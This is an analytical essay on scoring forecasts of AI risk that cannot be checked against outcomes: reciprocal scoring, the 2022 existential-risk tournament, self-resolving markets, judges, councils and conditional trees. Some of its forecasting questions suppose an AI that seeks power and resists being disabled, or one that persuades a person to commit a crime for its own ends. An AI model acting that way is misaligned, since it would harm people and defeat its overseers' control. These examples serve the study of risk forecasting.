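If everyone's estimates are noisy but unbiased, her own estimate is her best guess of both quantities, so she reports it honestly. Her expected loss from error is then (α + π)/e. If each unit of effort reduces her payoff by c, she chooses e = √((α + π)/c), so she puts in more effort when the prize is larger. Without reciprocal scoring, the organizer of a tournament about 2100 can't use a prize to increase effort in this way. But the result requires unbiased estimates, and nobody can verify that estimates of AI risk are unbiased.

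Karger and his co-authors list four ways reciprocal scoring could go wrong. Forecasters might adjust their answers to match a bias they expect in the other team, ignore evidence the other team lacks, do too little work, or collude with a friend on the other team. The proposed remedies include recruiting people with strong records, making them contribute visibly to team discussions, and keeping team membership anonymous.

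The remedy for private evidence is large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This estimate is too optimistic because the target is a median, so whoever finds the article must also persuade about half of her teammates. Evidence that one forecaster holds in confidence won't reach the other team.

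### A test against real outcomes

The researchers tested whether the method reduces accuracy by using it on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the high temperature in Central Park. For each quantity, they gave five estimates, ranging from their 5th percentile to their 95th.

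Everyone received $5, and five people in each group could win $100. One group competed to come closest to the real outcomes, using a method participants knew as Brier scoring. The reciprocal group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, a lottery decided the winners regardless of accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

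| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five forecasts | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The figures are group medians. Errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. On the middle forecast, the main measure, the reciprocal group and the group scored on outcomes did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery group. On all five forecasts together, the group scored on outcomes did significantly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03).

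That second result may reflect narrower ranges rather than better knowledge. The measure adds up the squared distances between the five numbers and the outcome, so it favors narrow ranges even when a wide range would be more honest. The group scored on outcomes gave narrower typical ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two. Its training had included an example in which the narrower range scored better.

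The more serious limitation is that the reciprocal group was predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, rather than those of its own members or a rival team. The superforecasters were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so they still had an incentive to be accurate. Each question also came with a link to historical data, so a conscientious participant and the panel would have looked at much the same numbers. The experiment is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a respected panel's forecasts as to match real outcomes. It provides little evidence about two panels scored only against each other on a question without data.

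The choice of forecasters also mattered more than the choice of scoring method. Reciprocal scoring improved on the lottery by 0.18 standard deviations on the main measure, and the superforecasters were a further 0.35 ahead.

### Two teams forecast the pandemic

The other study did score two teams against each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters for a two-week tournament on American deaths from COVID-19. Members forecast total deaths in 2020 and 2021. For each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, they also forecast deaths in 2020 if the government adopted it immediately, and they answered some of these questions for 2021. Nobody could ever observe most of these outcomes, because the government was not going to adopt every policy in turn.

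Forecasters assume that the policy is adopted "immediately", with everything else unchanged, so that their forecasts isolate its effect. Otherwise, a forecaster could expect more deaths in a year with a mask mandate even if she thought that mandates save lives, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with rank correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, and the median forecaster thought it would save 48,000 in 2020. Later research supported their low rankings for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but later research found only weak evidence for such orders, although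 the orders studied were often looser than the one in the question.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and both were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but reported deaths had reached almost 317,000 by September 29. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000 in the whole year. The pandemic surprised many good forecasters, and two misses on related questions don't discredit this group. But the reciprocal bonuses did not depend on accuracy, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted 400,000 deaths for 2021 would have earned less than one who said 110,000.

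Afterwards, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Seven people selected as a reason that their own team's median was a good proxy for the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". The platform displayed their own team's median, so it was easy to copy. Karger and his co-authors consider the 15% difference minimal, but more than a third of a carefully selected group departed from the honest reporting that the theory predicts.

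### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of its results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear, climate or general existential risks. The tournament had 172 questions, with deadlines ranging from a couple of years to the end of the century.

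The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then combined the two kinds of team so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments. In the last stage, participants read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again.

Nobody can collect a prize after extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organizers therefore used most of the prize money to reward arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses about what other participants would answer.

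That last reward used a modified form of reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues called shadowing in their 2022 plan. For each question that will take decades to resolve, the organizer also asks participants to predict the others' median answer. A participant who puts extinction risk at 20% but expects the others' median to be 1% can report both numbers, so she no longer has to misreport her belief to win the prize. But the prize depends only on her prediction of the others' median, so she earns nothing for the accuracy of her own estimate.

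The planners hoped that fast feedback would keep people careful when forecasting distant events. Tetlock had earlier found that experts with strong theories made bolder forecasts when they would not learn the outcome for years. In the plan's illustration, forecasts 25 years ahead keep about 59% of their short-term accuracy with reciprocal scoring and 24% without it. The planners based these figures on guesses about how quickly accuracy declines.

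In the headline questions, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. If humanity permanently lost control to AI but people stayed alive, that would count as neither. The extinction estimates below also appear in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

| Caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
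|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 18% | 25% |

The shares in the last row are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any particular person's belief. They suggest that the two groups disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The experts' figure for catastrophe is almost six times the superforecasters', but their implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction is only 1.4 times as high. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports superforecaster medians of 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction.

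Four months of discussion left the gap almost unchanged. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassing feedback is far off. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If that is the explanation, the prospect of quick feedback from reciprocal scoring did not have the effect the planners had hoped for.

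A short-run forecast could also look moderate simply because a person expects the danger to arrive later. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* objects to explaining the gap by motivated reasoning, since the argument works equally well in reverse. Experts might exaggerate the risk because it makes their work seem important, or play it down because they think of themselves as building something wonderful.

### Better judges or better guessers

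The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of risk from every source. These participants may have been better judges, in which case their lower estimates deserve more weight. Predicting what careful people will conclude requires knowing the evidence and weighing it as they would, and earlier work had found that people who do this well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions.

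The finding could also arise if nobody had any special insight. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the median will usually guess it best. Estimates of extinction risk bunch near zero, with a long tail of high answers. For example, if five participants believe 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 30%, and each expects the others to agree with them, the median is 1%. Measured in percentage points, the three participants with the lowest estimates predict it best, each with an error of less than one point, while the other two miss by 9 and 29 points. This ranking doesn't depend on the true risk, so it would be the same even if that risk were 30%.

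Karger and colleagues (2025) report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. Both readings could explain this, since a poor judge of risk might also be a poor judge of people, and people with extreme views who assume that others share them will make the same mistake.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The first reading would be more convincing if forecasters who were more accurate about events had also given lower estimates of risk. The result favors the view that the best predictors of others were good at locating the consensus, though short-run questions may require different skills from long-run ones.

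Locating the consensus is still useful. Someone who can predict the answers of both superforecasters and AI experts probably understands their dispute, and a policy-maker might reasonably prefer her advice to that of someone who can't. But her ability to predict their answers isn't evidence that the consensus is right.

### When a whole group is wrong

Suppose both teams put the risk of some disaster at 1% because they rely on the same mistaken assumption, and the true figure is 10%. Their medians match, so everyone collects nearly the full prize. A forecaster who spots the mistake and reports 10% has a penalty of 0.0081. If she gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth, the model's formula makes her best report

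0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

Even if every forecaster on both teams notices the mistake, they may all keep answering 1% because each expects the others to. A larger prize encourages more research, but it also makes this problem worse because forecasters have more to lose by departing from the group's answer.

The format of a question can produce a shared error of this kind. In a public survey that ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. Tournament participants were probably less susceptible, since most had experience with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. But if everyone answers in percentages, all the answers can contain the same distortion, and comparing them will not reveal it.

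The planners accept most of this. In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues write that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" and may reflect "shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scoring a silver standard, for use when the gold standard of real outcomes is unavailable. They argue that team members have strong records and every reason to expect careful work from each other, and that other parts of a tournament can check the results against near-term events.

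They also warn that the method breaks down if forecasters can guess the other team's answer from its reputation. In their example, a team expects "crazy China hawks" to be obsessed with biological war and copies the obsession. Superforecasters are supposed to avoid this problem because their views on a new topic are hard to guess. On AI risk, the problem was difficult to avoid even in 2022, because anyone who followed the subject knew that AI safety researchers tended to give high numbers. A participant could predict those numbers without examining any arguments.

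The plan calls for trusting reciprocal scores only where they reduce random scatter in forecasts, reduce bias, or predict real events. Less scatter is weak evidence on its own, because forecasters who are paid for agreeing will tend to agree. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer. The plan therefore relies on real events, and pairs long-run questions with questions about early warning signs that resolve within a few years.

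## Questions settled by judges, panels or later forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, both teams answer at about the same time with much the same evidence, so they can easily share a mistake. Someone who answers later, with everyone else's forecasts and her own evidence, should come closer to the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use that later forecast in place of the outcome. Other designs appoint a judge or a panel to decide in 2030 or 2050 what has happened. Either way, forecasters have to predict somebody's judgement, which can differ from the actual outcome.

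### A market that needs no outcome

In a self-resolving market, forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her private evidence and reports a probability. The market has the same fixed chance of closing after each report. When it closes, the organizer scores the earlier reports against the last one, so a question about 2100 can pay out within weeks.

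Write r for the last forecaster's probability, q for the report the organizer is scoring, and m for the report just before it. The payment is

r × ln(q / m) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − m))

This is the improvement in cross-entropy, which is the average logarithmic penalty for reporting q if the event happens with probability r. A forecaster earns money by moving the market towards the last report and loses money by moving it away. If r were 1 or 0, the formula would be the ordinary logarithmic score, measured relative to the previous forecast.

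The last k forecasters receive a flat fee because too few people come after them to provide a good check. Since the market ends at random, forecasters cannot know whether they are among the last k. An organizer who wants an average of 20 scored reports and six flat fees sets α at 1/26, which gives each forecaster a 79% chance that her accuracy will affect her pay. Each scored payment is measured from the previous report, so together they equal the difference in score between the last scored report and the opening probability. If the market opens at 50%, the organizer pays at most ln 2, or 0.69 units, plus the flat fees.

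### Three forecasters

Suppose the market opens at 50%, which Ines, Jonas and Mei all consider reasonable before they see any evidence. Each then consults a private source that is right 75% of the time. Ines's source indicates "yes", so she reports 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Jonas's source also indicates "yes", so he raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Mei's source indicates "no", so she lowers the odds back to 3 to 1. The market then closes, and only Mei receives the flat fee.

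| Forecaster | Source points to | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | 75% | +0.13 |
| Jonas | Yes | 90% | −0.09 |
| Mei | No | 75% | Flat fee |

Jonas lost even though he reasoned correctly and reported honestly, which can happen under any scoring rule. Before Mei answered, he saw a 70% chance that her source would agree with his. If it had, she would have reported 96% and he would have earned 0.14. Including the 30% chance that the sources disagreed, his expected payment was +0.07. If he had pretended that his source pointed to "no" and reported 50%, his expected payment would have been only +0.03.

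Forecasters scored by cross-entropy against a later forecast can sometimes score higher by lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster's evidence will leave her at either 49% or 99%, and the second forecaster knows almost nothing. Suppose the first forecaster believes 49%. If she says so, the second will also answer about 49%, and she will score roughly zero relative to an opening forecast of 50%. If she claims 99%, the second will believe her and answer about 99%, and she will score 0.64. Cross-entropy gives a higher score to two confident forecasts that agree than to two uncertain ones.

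The remedy is to have more people report between the liar and the last forecaster. If each of them contributes independent evidence, their evidence eventually outweighs the lie. For sources that are right 75% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees honesty when the last forecaster has evidence from at least six people who reported after the one being paid. The three-person market is too small to meet that condition, although honesty still earns more than lying there. When evidence comes in finer gradations, more people are needed because a small exaggeration is harder to outweigh.

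The result is that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. It rests on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about one another.
- They would all give the same probability if they had the same evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so readers can work out what a forecaster saw from what she reported.
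- Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed.
- Nobody's evidence is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

All but the last of these assumptions are also standard for ordinary prediction markets, but there the outcome corrects mistakes. For AI risk, the second and fourth look especially doubtful. People who have read the same arguments still disagree widely, and much of what they know comes from the same few essays. Suppose Ines, Jonas and Mei had all read the same article, which supports 75%, and each mistook the others' reports for independent evidence. The market would rise from 75% to 90% to 96%, and both Ines and Jonas would profit.

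### Is the price a bubble?

In the trading version of a self-resolving market, a "yes" contract pays whatever probability the last trader sets. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance should therefore buy at 80 cents if she expects the last trader to say 90%. A natural objection is that such a market is a bubble with no underlying value, whereas even an overpriced share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits.

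Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone expects everyone else to report 90% regardless of the evidence, nobody gains by reporting anything else. But they argue that most of the group would prefer the equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly, because later forecasters can expect to earn money in it too. If the opening forecast is 50% and everyone then reports 90%, the first to do so earns 0.37 and the rest earn nothing, because she has left them nothing to improve.

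That gives forecasters a reason not to start a bubble, but it doesn't help anyone already in one. A forecaster who reports an honest 50% when everyone else is committed to 90% loses 0.37. The paper also considers paying people sooner by scoring each report against the report made a fixed number of steps later. That version has a worse equilibrium, in which forecasters alternate between 0% and 100% and collect unlimited payments. The preferred design therefore scores everyone against the same final report.

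The objection is too strong if forecasters bring real evidence, because the market price then reflects that evidence even if nobody ever learns the outcome. A market on the effect of a health policy, for example, could draw on many partly independent studies. Forecasters have much less evidence about human extinction, so the price would depend mostly on the probability they started with, and no later event would correct it in time.

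### Evidence from experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues support their design with proofs and call experiments the most important next step. They describe earlier tests of related schemes as limited and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check, and finds the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". It advises against using these methods in science, policy or business yet.

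Lehmann mainly blames complexity. A payment rule can't motivate people who don't understand it, and few experiment participants would understand a cross-entropy formula with a random ending. Simpler rules can encourage people to withhold private evidence, as reciprocal scoring sometimes does. For example, if two people win a prize for giving a picture the same label, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx will write "lynx" because the other player probably won't know the species.

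The most encouraging results come from paying people for closeness to a combination of other people's answers. Lehmann reports that when Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tried this on unlikely events, it improved accuracy about as much as scoring against real outcomes did. In a study of Australian box-office revenues, people paid for closeness to the median did better than random guessing, but much worse than when they were scored on actual revenues. The two methods were used on different films, so the films scored on actual revenues may have been easier to forecast. Like the reciprocal scoring trial, these studies don't test whether a long chain of forecasters stays honest when no outcome will ever arrive.

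### Appointing a named judge

A judge can also help when the outcome is observable but hard to define. Sempere (2023) reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Question writers can choose one definition and accept that it may not capture what they meant to ask about, or leave the decision to someone whose judgement forecasters respect.

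One question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, which included playing the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and holding a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. These tests are fairly clear, but an AI system could outperform people at most jobs and still not count because nobody had trained it on the game.

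Another question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives these medians, from about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts:

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

Bostrom can take account of developments that no question writer foresaw. But a forecaster now has to predict both the technology and the man:

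P(he affirms) = P(AGI) × P(he affirms if it exists) + P(no AGI) × P(he affirms if it doesn't)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI will exist by 2030, and that Bostrom would say it exists 80% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if it didn't. She should then put the chance of him saying so at 13.5%, of which 9.5 percentage points come from futures in which he is wrong. The less likely an event is, the more such a forecast depends on how often the judge would wrongly say it had happened.

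The choice of judge seems to have affected the tournament's forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median of only 13% for AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI able to replace human labor completely, or an equally profound transformation. They presumably expected Bostrom to accept something less impressive. The comparison is rough because more people answered the survey than the Bostrom question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy.

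The superforecasters' median rises by 54 points between 2050 and 2100, which is also odd because Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 by then. Unless the rules provide for a successor, many of them must have ignored the judge and answered a different question, whether AGI would exist by 2100. Their answers may be more useful for that reason.

A question can also depend on whether a judge reports a given level of confidence. One resolves positively if Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about power-seeking AI, reports 90% confidence that a defined kind of AI exists. Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a similar question about methods for making an AI system report what it believes. It resolves positively if the people who posed that research problem judge some proposed solution more than 90% likely to work.

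This kind of threshold protects against a hasty "yes", but it makes the forecasts hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster trusts Carlsmith's judgement completely and thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI will exist by the deadline. She should expect his confidence then to average 50%. It might be 90% in five futures out of nine and zero in the rest, or it might still be 50% in all of them. Her forecast could therefore be anywhere from zero to 56%, depending on how clear she expects the evidence to be. If the question resolved to whatever probability Carlsmith stated, her best forecast under the Brier score would be 50% in either case.

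### Resolution councils

Relying on a panel is less risky than relying on one person, who may die, lose interest or hold an eccentric view. Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduces a "resolution council" of researchers with technical expertise in AI, along with a dictionary of terms and a database of 76 questions. Any forecasting project could ask the council to settle its disputes.

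Some of those disputes concern things that AI could have done but nobody tried. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could learn to play Othello at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go that way, and its method would very probably have worked for Othello too. If nobody had run the experiment, the prediction would still resolve "no" under a strict rule, but a council could decide that the forecaster was right.

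Sempere's list, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, uses a council much more widely. The council would estimate how much China had spent on training AI models, and decide whether researchers had predicted a large model's misbehaviour from its internal workings. It would also rate whether American, European and Chinese regulation had made AI safer. Finally, it would give a probability that an AI had persuaded a person to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes, and Sempere notes that the forecasting platform would have to accept answers between yes and no.

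These questions suit a council because its members would know more at the deadline than forecasters know now. Other items on the list lack that advantage, such as the question of how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. Sempere comments that a council could answer it, but that this "defeats the point a bit", since its members might know no more than the forecasters. If the training run passed without a catastrophe, the council would still have to guess how likely one had been.

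Organizers can also ask forecasters what another group will predict a year from now. Sempere warns that chaining forecasts this way adds "layers of indirection" and more work for whoever runs the questions. It also makes it easier for readers to mistake a forecast of the group's prediction for a forecast of the outcome itself.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made that mistake in 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which launched that June and regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own. People might well disagree in 2030 about which scenario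 fitted best, so the institute planned to ask the panel then. Respondents had to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario.

On average, the experts predicted that rapid progress would get 23% of the votes and slow progress 28%. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate who expects 48% of the vote in a two-way election may have very little chance of winning.

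To see how far apart the two numbers can be, let p be a respondent's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let a be the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. Her predicted share should be

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Four people with very different beliefs could all correctly answer 23%:

| Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Predicted share |
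|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | n/a | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the person in the third row, who expects the panel to be unanimous and always right, predicts a share equal to her probability. This match depends on the scoring rule. The panel used squared error, under which her best answer is the average of the shares she thinks possible. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been the median, which is zero.

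After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute changed its report and online summary. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The words "most closely" also matter, because respondents had to choose the best match from three scenarios. Even the slow scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who thought AI had fallen short of that would still have to choose "slow".

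The corrected report accurately describes what the institute asked, but respondents may have understood the question differently. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, with no reminder at the end that the answer should be a share of votes. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. If many others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the corrected sentence misdescribes their answers, and the 23% combines estimates of vote share with probabilities of rapid progress.

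Karger defended the institute's decision to ask about the panel. He argued that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for accuracy. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, since this was one question out of 18. But it came closest of the 18 to asking how fast AI will advance overall, so readers were likely to quote it.

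One of the critics suggested asking respondents separately how likely they think rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it if progress really is rapid. Nobody could score the first answer objectively, but it is the number readers thought they were seeing. The other two would let the institute reward accuracy and see how much each respondent trusts the panel.

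## Conditional trees: measuring what a near-term question says about extinction

A panel can settle which scenario came true by 2030, but its verdict matters only if it should change somebody's estimate of the long-run danger. Question writers have mostly relied on instinct to judge whether it should. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked experts which events would change their minds about AI, wrote forecasting questions about those events, and calculated how much a forecaster would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

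### From an interview to a question

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that may or may not happen, with branches showing how each one changes the probability of a final outcome. In the study's made-up example, learning that a person is vaccinated halves the estimated chance of infection, and learning that they were exposed then multiplies it by 3.5.

Interviewers spent about an hour each with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They first asked for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewee then thought of events that would raise that probability a lot and that they considered at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030. The interviewee chose the best event, gave an updated probability of extinction, and repeated the exercise for later dates, often 2050 and 2070, assuming the earlier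 event had happened.

The experts were not a representative sample of their field. The researchers found them through their own funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%.

Few interviewees described an event precisely enough to score, so a team of eight wrote the resolution criteria afterwards. The team also loosened or removed conditions that made one answer nearly certain. This process produced 75 questions, though the study's appendix marks about 15 as never completed.

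Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these ratings, and those of five colleagues standing in for the experts, to pick a shortlist. They then asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven worried experts rated random parts of the same shortlist. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people trade on questions that users write.

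### How much an answer is worth

Write U for extinction caused by AI and c for the nearer event. A forecaster supplies P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), the probability of extinction if the event happens. The probability of extinction if it doesn't happen follows from these:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c))

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 3%, the event at 20%, and extinction given the event at 10%. Her probability of extinction if the event does not happen must then be 1.25%. Her probability of extinction given the event cannot exceed 15%, because above that, the event and extinction together would be more likely than extinction overall. Forecasters in the study often exceeded this limit at first, and the survey software asked them to revise.

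The size of a change from an old probability p to a new one p′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p′, p) = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This is the expected gain in logarithmic score from reporting p′ instead of p, if p′ is right. In the example it is 0.0530 if the event happens and 0.0067 if it doesn't. The value of information weights the two by their probabilities:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

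VOI = 0.2 × 0.0530 + 0.8 × 0.0067 = 0.0160

The most that anyone could learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself. The value of that is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is:

H = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)) = 0.1347

The question would remove about 12% of her uncertainty on average (0.0160 / 0.1347). About a third of that reduction comes from the reassuring answer, "no", because it is four times as likely as "yes".

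The division allows comparisons between forecasters who start from very different estimates. A forecaster who puts extinction at 0.25% has an entropy of 0.0175, while one who puts it at 17% has 26 times as much. Without the division, every question would look nearly worthless to the first forecaster.

VOI also accounts for how likely an event is, not just how much it would change the forecast. If an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance would raise the forecaster's estimate from 3% to 60%, a question about it has only about 1% of the maximum VOI. A related measure, value of discrimination, estimates how much an answer would narrow a disagreement between two people.

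### Which questions scored well

The scores below are average percentages of the maximum. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or work by 2030 ("administrative disempowerment") | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
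| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
| A machine matches graduate students in a broad exam by 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
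| A language model beats a top chess player by 2028 | Platform | 0.00% | Not asked |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated were more informative than all ten from the platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

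The comparison favors the interviews, because most of their questions had passed a filter for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. As a check, the researchers also shortlisted two interview questions at random from the half that the filter ranked lower. Those scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the platform questions. The study is therefore decent evidence that interviewing experts and filtering their suggestions produces more informative questions than choosing popular ones. It doesn't show that the interviews were necessary, since nobody applied the same filter to the hundreds of other AI questions on the platforms.

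A single respondent also accounts for most of the score for administrative disempowerment. This superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a score of 25% of the maximum. By this forecaster's numbers, half the risk of extinction from AI this century comes from scenarios in which the event happens before 2030. The other seven superforecasters' scores average about 0.5% of the maximum. Without this answer, the average for the interview questions resolving by 2030 falls from 1.2% to 0.8%, which is still more than six times the average for the platform questions.

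The question on a million deaths also ranks first because of one person's answer, and it had missed the original shortlist. The filter ranked questions by the superforecasters' median rating, which an extreme answer barely affects, while the final table uses the mean. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That may be so, but using the mean makes the ranking depend on who happened to take part. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two individual questions differed significantly in either group.

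The experts, who were the group most worried about AI, expected to learn little from questions that could be scored this decade. Their average score was 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving later, a significant difference (p = .043). They also rated the platform question about a broad exam above all but two of the interview questions they saw, so the ninefold advantage may hold only for sceptics.

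### What the wording captures and loses

The question on administrative disempowerment began as one expert's worry that AI would lock many people out of control over their own lives, for instance by putting them on a blacklist. In the expert's description, this would cause significant harm and the response would be inadequate. The finished question resolves "yes" if AI systems do any one of the following in any country by 2030:

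| What AI systems restrict | How many people | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all or a non-trivial part of their financial assets | At least 1% of the population, or domestic owners of assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year or more |
| Voting in a national election, in a liberal democracy | At least 5% of voting-age citizens | One election |
| Movement, through travel bans or loss of documents | More than 3% of residents | At least three months |
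| The internet, or lawful parts or functions of it | More than 10% of the population | At least three months |
| Certain types or areas of housing or employment, by legal restriction | More than 5% of citizens | At least a year |

The thresholds make the concern measurable, and they are well above most existing restrictions. For example, about 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction, half the threshold for voting.

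But the rules omit the inadequate response, and they count a restriction whether or not anyone wanted it. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 over possible financial crime. If fraud-detection software locked that many people out of their savings for a year, more than 1% of the country would be affected and the question would resolve "yes", even if the banks were satisfied with the software. An AI filter that kept a tenth of a country off a popular lawful website for three months would also count. But an AI system that quietly took control of a government ministry would not count unless it started shutting people out.

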